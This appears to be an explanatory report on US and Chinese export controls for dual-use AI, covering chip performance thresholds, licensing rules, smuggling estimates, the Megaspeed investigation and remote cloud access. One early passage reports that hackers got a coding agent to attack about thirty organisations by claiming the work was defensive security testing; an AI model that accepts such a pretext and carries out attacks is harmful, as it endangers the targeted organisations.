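# Regulating dual-use AI across rival states: model weights, computing power, surveillance and cyber tools

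## What dual-use AI is and how export controls work

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence whose chips, model files and software can serve both civilian and military purposes, or can be used both to protect and to harm. Governments regulate it mostly through export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, programs or know-how abroad or to a foreign person. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China in October 2022. It has since sought to control the files that hold a trained model, the computing power that data centres rent out and, in June 2026, the models that one company was running. China also has export controls, which its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers. Many other states base their controls on the common lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that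 decides by consensus.

U.S. law defines dual-use broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), an item is dual-use if it has both civilian uses and uses related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement.

AI chips are the clearest example of dual-use technology. The same processor can train a model to find tumours in scans or one to help design a missile, with no change to the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, has cited nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and the analysis of battlefield effects in its guidance on diverted chips.

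Programs that look for flaws in other software are harder to classify, because the search is the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give an example of each use. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the SQLite database engine in time for it to be fixed. Two months later the American developer Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. The hackers had told the model that the work was defensive security testing.

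A face-recognition system compares the faces in a camera feed with a list of faces, so the same system can find missing children or dissidents who went to a protest, depending on whose photographs are on the list. Such systems fall within ECRA's reach because its definition of dual-use items mentions law enforcement, and Congress listed protecting human rights among the purposes of export controls.

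All of these items are "two-sided" (a working label, not a legal term) because each has uses a government wants and uses it fears. The label also means here that a state that restricts its rival is subject to that rival's restrictions. Washington can withhold chips and models, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could withhold future models from countries that adopted Chinese ones as insurance against American pressure.

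### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends more on numbers than on instructions written by people. Its developer starts with an architecture, a fixed plan of multiplications and additions, and fills it with more or less random numbers. In training, the developer's computers run examples through the plan, measure how far each answer is from the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of rounds, these numbers are the model weights. The weights and the architecture are enough to run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

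Producing a model's weights takes far more equipment than storing them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and regulators have used 10^26 operations as a threshold for the most advanced models. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would need about 116 days. A government that wants to slow a rival's training can therefore target the large, expensive collection of chips it requires, at least until the training ends.

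The developer then decides whether to release the file. If it keeps a closed-weight model on its own servers, users send questions and receive answers over the internet, so the developer can see the traffic and refuse customers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, alter it and share it without the developer's involvement.

Cloud computing complicates export controls because chips and their users can be in different countries. A cloud provider rents out its machines over a network, so a company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia. A company that rents chips can run any program it likes and keep the resulting weights, whereas a customer of a closed model receives only the model's answers.

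### From the control list to the licence

ECRA is the statute, and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the detailed rules made under it. BIS writes the rules, decides on licences and pursues violations. Exporters work through five questions from BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons programme. Exporters answer these questions themselves and are liable if they get them wrong.

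Suppose an American company wants to sell servers full of AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. It must first determine whether the EAR apply. They cover everything located in the United States, American-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made goods, so the servers are covered. The EAR do not cover most published software and technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "published" as available to the public with no restriction on passing it further, and posting on the open internet is enough. Files for making gun parts and some encryption software remain covered even when published. There is no such exception for AI, so a developer can take its model weights outside the EAR by posting them for anyone to download.

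Every entry on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for hardware, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip is covered depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), the legal measure of its speed. From January 2025 the list also included 4E091, with E for technology, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), BIS never enforced that control and deleted the entry in November 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are classified as EAR99, and most of them are exported without a licence.

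For an ordinary listed item, the exporter then looks up the reason for control, such as national security or missile technology, and checks it against the Country Chart, a grid in which an X means that the destination needs a licence. AI chips have their own country rules. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to a forbidden buyer. The Malaysian sale therefore needs a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter files the required reports.

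The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a licence is also required when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, even if the chips are delivered elsewhere. Group D:5 consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, so a sale to a Chinese firm's branch in Norway needs a licence.

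BIS also keeps public lists of buyers it distrusts, the best known being the Entity List. For years, a listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended them to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the new rule less than two months later. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) attributes the suspension to trade negotiations with China, which makes it an early example of the second kind of two-sidedness. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

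An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, or for whom, even where the item alone would not need one. BIS applies such controls to work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and they cover EAR99 items as well as listed ones. The November 2026 rule added an end-use control for AI chips, which requires a licence when the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other D:5 countries. If the Malaysian operator has such tenants, this control is a second reason the sale needs a licence. For an identical sale to a Norwegian operator with the same tenants, it would be the only reason. "Knowledge" has a wider meaning in law than in ordinary speech. BIS (2024) guidance to industry includes awareness of a high probability,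 which can be inferred from wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller can't escape the requirement by choosing not to ask.

If an export needs a licence, the exporter checks whether a standing exception applies and, if none does, submits an application. Officials review applications under a stated policy, which can matter more than the licence requirement itself. A presumption of denial comes close to prohibition, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though they still needed a licence.

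### Exports that cross no border, and goods from abroad

American law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a page for staff of the physics laboratory in California, gives reading specifications, talking, and hands-on training with controlled equipment as examples. If a chip design company in Texas would need a licence to send a design file to Beijing, it also needs one to show the file to a Chinese engineer in its own office. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under ECRA, so the company needs no licence to show the file to an engineer with a green card. The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the machine-readable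 form.

Unlike most export controls, which apply to everyone, an is-informed letter binds only the company or university that receives it. BIS uses these letters to require a licence for sending specific items to specific parties or places, or for specific activities, and explains in each one how it will review applications. It also sends "red flag" letters, which only warn a seller about a customer. Ignoring an is-informed letter can bring civil or criminal penalties, like any other violation, and a shipment already on its way must stop until a licence is granted. The letters let officials act quickly because they need not publish a rule first, but nobody else learns what is restricted. The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter in June 2026 to require licences for foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models.

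American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods rests on two tests. Under the first, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed or terrorism-listed countries. For some sensitive goods, any amount is enough. The second test, the foreign direct product rule, covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also covers items made in a foreign plant if the plant, or an essential machine in it, is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts as essential. A chip with no American content can therefore fall under American law because one machine on its production line was made with American technology. BIS applies a version of this rule to advanced AI chips bound for anywhere in the world, and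 kept that worldwide reach in November 2026. An item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence; that depends on its destination, buyer and use.

US export controls can apply to goods that foreign companies make abroad. Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS imposed a civil penalty of about $36 million on the German engineering company Robert Bosch in June 2026. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had used equipment derived from American technology to make sensors and automotive software for the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates. According to BIS, Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to handle the relevant rule when it appeared in 2020.

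BIS brings civil cases itself, starting with a charging letter, and the Justice Department prosecutes crimes. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million because it had wrongly treated machines as foreign-made after moving their assembly to South Korea. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allows. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced about $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for a further $215 million, enough to more than double its enforcement team. But a fine comes years after the goods have arrived and does not recover them, as with the sensors in the Bosch case.

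### Control after the sale

How much that matters depends on the item. The comparison below assumes that the first sale or release was lawful and that the seller's government later changed its mind.

| Item | Can it be counted? | Can it be copied? | Can it be recalled? | Can it be cut off later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, one by one, though smuggling spoils the count | Not without an advanced factory | Hardly ever | In part, by ending repairs and updates |
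| Rented compute | Yes, from the provider's meters | No | The chips never left, but the tenant keeps what it trained | Yes |
| Model weights | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No | No, once others hold the file |
| Access to a closed model | Yes, by account and request | In part, by distillation (training another model on its answers) | The weights never left, but the answers did | Yes, within days |
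| Surveillance or cyber software | By licences sold, not by copies made | Often, unless the vendor has locked it | Rarely | Only if it depends on the vendor's keys, updates or servers |

The last row matters legally because much commercial software stops working unless the vendor renews a licence key, and BIS gives these keys the same export classification number as the software or hardware they unlock. If a police force buys a program that needs no export licence and is later added to the Entity List, the vendor needs a licence to supply the next renewal key. The vendor may then have to let the program lapse, even though every copy stays where it is. Regulators can't cut off a program this way if it runs indefinitely without its maker.

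Rented compute and model access are the easiest to switch off, but for a long time they were the least regulated. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS had historically not broadly regulated remote access to the functions of controlled items. The traditional rules apply when an item moves or someone reveals controlled information, and neither happens when a customer in Shanghai uses a rented server in Malaysia. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as bringing the treatment of remote use closer to the controls on physical shipment. The provider then has to identify its customers and their owners, and keep checking for as long as the service runs.

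## Chips: performance limits, licences and their measured effect

Chip shipments are easier to police than rented servers or copied files. Advanced AI chips are physical goods that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A large training run takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. TSMC's most advanced production lines depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only firm that sells machines for printing the finest circuit patterns. A government can control most of the world's supply if it can regulate these three companies, and the foreign direct product rule extends American law to much of what TSMC and ASML make.

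BIS first applied that control to AI chips in late August 2022, when it told Nvidia and its American competitor AMD by letter that they needed a licence to send their most powerful chips to China. The general rule that followed in October, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites China's strategy of military-civil fusion, which uses civilian technology to modernise the armed forces. The revision a year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), states that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance systems. BIS added that it did not want to undercut American leadership in technology or interfere unduly with trade. The limits have changed several times since, and each change has involved a trade-off between security and these other aims.

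### How the law measures a chip

The 2023 rule defines a chip's total processing performance as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist mostly of this operation. Engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the formula doubles MacTOPS. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

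NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, its leading data-centre chip when the first controls took effect, lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The regulation uses the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. The datasheet already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the figure needs no further doubling and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, because the chip is half as fast on numbers twice as long.

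Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and its specifications are harder to check. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer who had found specifications only on unofficial sites asked for official ones, and the reply suggested contacting the sales team. Resellers and the technical press give 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. If that figure is right, the H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 15 per cent of the H100's.

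A limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade. A manufacturer could cut an H100 into quarters, each with a TPP of 3,958, and sell four times as many. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19, and each quarter would have the same density.

The 2023 rule combines the two measures into an upper and a lower band. A data-centre chip falls into the upper band if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It falls into the lower band if its TPP is from 2,400 to 4,800 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. The H20, which has a density of about 2.9, was almost certainly designed to miss the lower band. Its TPP is 32 points too low for the first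 test, and its density is about 0.3 too low for the second.

### Chips built to fit the limits

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt at a chip just within the rules. The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition had a technical rationale, since developers split a large model across many chips that must constantly pass results to one another. But it let Nvidia comply by slowing only the connection, without reducing the chip's processing power. The company sold Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, both with links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 had the same processing score as the H100.

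The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then, selling H800s to China required a licence because the 2023 revision had dropped connection speed from the test, but chips already delivered still worked.

When companies complained that the 2022 rule had taken effect too quickly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers. But BIS did not close the gap in the rule until its 2023 revision, a year later, and Chinese companies could buy H800s for much of that year. The revision also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to more countries, and to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, wherever they take delivery.

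The H20 exposed a different gap, which is that TPP measures arithmetic but not memory. When a model writes a reply, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each new fragment of text, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. Sellers put the H20's memory bandwidth at 4 terabytes a second, above the 3.35 on the H100's datasheet. The H20 was therefore rather good for running a large model, though it was poor for training one.

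In April 2025 the Trump administration closed that gap by letter instead of by rule, a step Miller & Chevalier records as new restrictions on certain companies' AI chips. Nvidia told investors it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip with comparable memory or connection speed, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration reversed course and said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

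### Licensed sales of the H200

JD Supra reports that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government. According to Lenovo Press's specifications, the H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so its total processing performance (TPP) is also 15,832, but its memory is faster, at 4.8 terabytes a second. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sale to China the same administration had stopped eight months earlier.

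BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The rule moves chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review. BIS presumably based the TPP limit on the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. An exporter who cannot meet the rule's conditions still faces a presumption of denial.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau combined may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. A chip designed only for China would fail the first and last of these conditions, so the rule gives Nvidia a reason to sell China chips it already sells in the United States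 rather than build another H20.

Under the remaining conditions, the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network. The exporter must list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who belong to companies from those places. A sample from every batch must be tested in the United States, by an independent laboratory headquartered there, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application claims.

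The easing covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from third countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. An application to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou could therefore succeed, but one for its operations in Malaysia would probably be denied. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia must first bring them into the United States, where it pays a 25 per cent import tariff and the laboratory tests them, before exporting them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips when they are imported.

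Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. If all ten buyers received that many, the total would be about 100,000 chips at $24,000 apiece, so the sales and delivery figures are consistent. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them, but gave no reason. By then Beijing had restricted H200 imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong.

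The table below shows the American position in early December 2026 on sales to buyers in China who are not on a restricted list.

| Data-centre chip | TPP | Treatment of a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips below both bands | Under 1,600, or somewhat more at low density | No licence needed on grounds of performance |
| Chips in the lower band | 1,600 to 4,800, depending on density | Exporter may use an exception after notifying BIS |
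| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | As for the H200 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | About 36,000 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

The H200 row is currently theoretical for Nvidia. Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast.

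### How many restricted chips reached China anyway

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and the available figures measure different things. The most recent comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the firm's claim, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million H100s. The count would be about two million if the 1.5 gigawatts covers the chips alone, and lower if many of them are newer models that draw more power.

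An earlier estimate was much lower. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The two figures are compatible because this one covers a single year, while the other is a running total that includes the much larger chip shipments of 2025 and 2026. Both are inferred from partial evidence, and the wide range for 2024 suggests that little of the trade leaves a record.

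Court records give a firmer but smaller number of smuggled chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the businessman and his company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which is about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. On the day of the announcement, Trump said he would allow H200 sales under licence. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with an American server maker over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers.

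Prosecutions give only a minimum figure for chip smuggling. They show that organised diversion exists and that single schemes can be large, but the number of cases depends on how many agents are investigating, and cases reach court long after the shipments. If SemiAnalysis is right, smuggling has brought in perhaps ten times as many chips as the licensed H200 sales reported so far.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

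The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major buyer of Nvidia chips. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), an agency account of CNN's reporting, the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024 as part of a wider probe of foreign companies suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Two years later the government had not designated Megaspeed a potential threat to national security. In early November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over that reluctance at a meeting in the White House Situation Room.

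Trump defended the delay, saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". If that was the reason, the United States held back enforcement against a company in a third country because China might retaliate, and Beijing did not have to announce anything. House Democrats have since asked for records of how officials handled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

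The affair reached Congress partly because of an undisclosed relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned in November over reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he acknowledged for the first time, at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He had made a similar admission that week during 11 hours of questioning by House members.

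Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report Huang's explanation that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud providers, and that the diversion happened further down this chain. Asked about the companies that rent out computing power, Huang answered that their users were "not my customers". He also told senators that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and described new software for locating chips. Nvidia was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned of only from recent press reports.

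Whether that is a legal defence depends on what Nvidia had been told. The law defines "knowledge" broadly, so a company that ignored an official warning about a buyer could not defend itself by saying it lacked proof. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia for this reason. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

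The hearing established that chips were being smuggled, which analysts had asserted and Nvidia had doubted. Nobody at the hearing estimated the scale of the smuggling.

### Chinese chips and computing power

China's own output is nearly as hard to measure. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. This was an estimate of capacity rather than a count, and Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chip in 2026, roughly the number of H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

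The Chinese figures that sound more precise measure overall chipmaking capacity. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, cites the monthly capacity of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. It was about 1.12 million wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) at the end of September, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. This total converts wafers of every size to an eight-inch equivalent and covers everything SMIC makes, including simple chips for cars and appliances. It shows that SMIC's capacity grew by about a tenth, but reveals almost nothing about how many AI chips the company can produce.

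Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Tao interviewed, is more useful on that point, because Chinese state media have little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in China's chip industry. He said that new factories had expanded the country's capacity for mainstream chips, but that the most advanced lithography machines remained a bottleneck.

Washington has also tried to keep Chinese designers from using other countries' factories. Since January 2025, overseas chipmakers have had to presume that the control on AI chips covers any advanced design from a company BIS has not approved. Morrison Foerster says the November 2026 rule, which mainly concerns rented computing power, left them fewer ways to rebut that presumption. In May 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might itself break American export law.

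Estimates of national computing power are based on a sample. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) used public reports on about 500 large AI computing clusters and found that the United States held about three quarters of their combined performance and China 15 per cent. The researchers believed their list covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Chinese owners have grown more secretive since the controls began, and an operator with smuggled chips has a strong reason not to announce them, so 15 per cent may well be too low. The figure also dates from spring 2025, before the H200 sales and most of the recent construction.

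### The gap between American and Chinese models

Washington ultimately cares about how capable China's models are. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines models' scores on many tests into a common scale, then counts the months between the first American model to reach a given level and the first Chinese one. Around the start of 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

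That measures the gap but not the effect of export controls on it, because the whole period falls after the first controls and there is no earlier baseline. For most of that period, Chinese developers could still get computing power from H800s bought while they were legal, H20s, rented machines abroad and smuggled chips. A developer can also narrow the gap by training on the answers of a rival's model, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch.

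If the controls take effect with a delay, the gap should grow as the older chips fall behind. Tao cites a CNBC forecast that it would widen through 2027 as access to Nvidia chips tightened and American companies made their models harder to copy. Xiang agreed, forecasting that the gap "could persist for quite some time" and pointing to the cost of building large training clusters.

### Whether the controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

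Supporters of the controls argue that they slow China because a developer with slower chips needs more of them or has to wait longer. Matching 10,000 H200s on TPP alone would take about 67,000 H20s, plus the buildings, electricity and networking to run them together. Xiang was right to tell Tao that deploying more chips can increase a system's computing power, but the lithography bottleneck limits how many China can make. For supporters, a delay may be enough, because if AI abilities are advancing quickly, a lag of even several months can matter to a military or an intelligence service.

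Opponents answer that the limits do permanent damage for a temporary delay. In comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage and intended to keep the controls as focused as possible. Huang has made the same case for years, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes his view that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". When BIS relaxed the limits in January, Kessler, once responsible for defending them, made the related argument, in BIS's announcement, that licensed H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

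The argument is about software as much as revenue. Programmers write AI code for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's tools, and moving it to another company's chips is laborious. Chinese developers who stay with Nvidia add to the programs that run best on American hardware, while those forced onto Huawei's chips help improve Huawei's software. There are signs of this. Tao notes that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei's chips, lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed the move to domestic chips.

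The revenue at stake is easier to establish. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20 and its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter show what it loses when sales stop. These figures don't show whether China will become self-sufficient in chips, and a government that considers the chips dangerous would accept the loss.

Both positions predict growth in Chinese chipmaking, so that growth doesn't show which is right. They differ over what would happen if American chips became available again, which licences for the H200 partly tested in 2026. If the controls had been the main reason Chinese buyers turned to domestic chips, the licences should have brought them back. The companies did want the chips, but Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports because, according to Reuters, it wants to reduce dependence on American technology. Renewed American sales would therefore not simply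 undo the push for self-sufficiency, since the Chinese government is now pursuing it for its own reasons.

Opponents of the controls can fairly object that Beijing made this choice after three years of American restrictions, including the sudden halt to H20 sales, and that the controls may have created the distrust that led it to turn down the H200. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence against the claim that selling more chips now would slow Huawei, but they do not show whether China would have pushed so hard for domestic chips without the 2022 rule.

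Smuggling is also relevant to the dispute. Companies do not usually take legal risks to buy a product they can replace at home, so smuggling on the scale SemiAnalysis describes would suggest that Chinese chips were still poor substitutes. It would also mean that the controls had withheld less than officials intended.

The most useful evidence would be a count of AI chips made in China, weighted by performance, and a reliable record of which chips were used to train each leading Chinese model. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Tao's newspaper that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks, which involve running models that are already trained. If leading Chinese developers also began to train their best models on domestic chips, and kept pace with American developers, the claim that the controls slow China would be much weaker.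 But in the clearest documented case, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips.

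## Renting computing power across borders

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips by renting time on them in a third country, without buying or smuggling any. Until November 2026, American law required a licence to ship an H100 to that company, but generally not to rent the company the same chip abroad.

The gap dates from January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion (its answer to a question about how the rules apply) on grid and cloud computing. BIS concluded that selling computing capacity is not an export, because the customer receives a service and the machine stays where it is. In a 2011 opinion, it extended this reasoning to deemed exports, so a provider did not need a licence just because its foreign administrators could see controlled data that customers had stored. BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim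 Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS took the same view of software that foreign customers used on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled know-how.

BIS left these opinions in place when it introduced the AI chip limits in 2022, so the limits covered the hardware but not the computation developers need it for.

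Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that federal prosecutors are investigating, operated in this gap. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. Renting out the chips was not in itself an export under the 2009 opinion, unlike the diversion to China that American officials suspect. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singaporean law enforcement. Those steps could stop new deliveries, but not the rental of chips that Megaspeed already had. That stock may be large, since *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed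 and Nvidia.

Estimates of the whole rental trade are rough. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its supply of advanced computing power by about 60 per cent. That implies a supply of roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents before rentals. The brief takes the 670,000 figure from a newsletter and treats it as a minimum. Even if the true number were half as large, Chinese companies would be renting several times as much computing power as they have bought through licensed H200 sales.

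### Identifying customers and changing the statute

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, much as banks must. A provider would have collected and checked each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and identified the account's owner. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers do the same and report any foreign customer training a large model that could help hackers. The proposal would mainly have let the government see who was renting, without requiring a licence. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing it. Even a final version would probably not have covered Megaspeed, because it is not an American provider.

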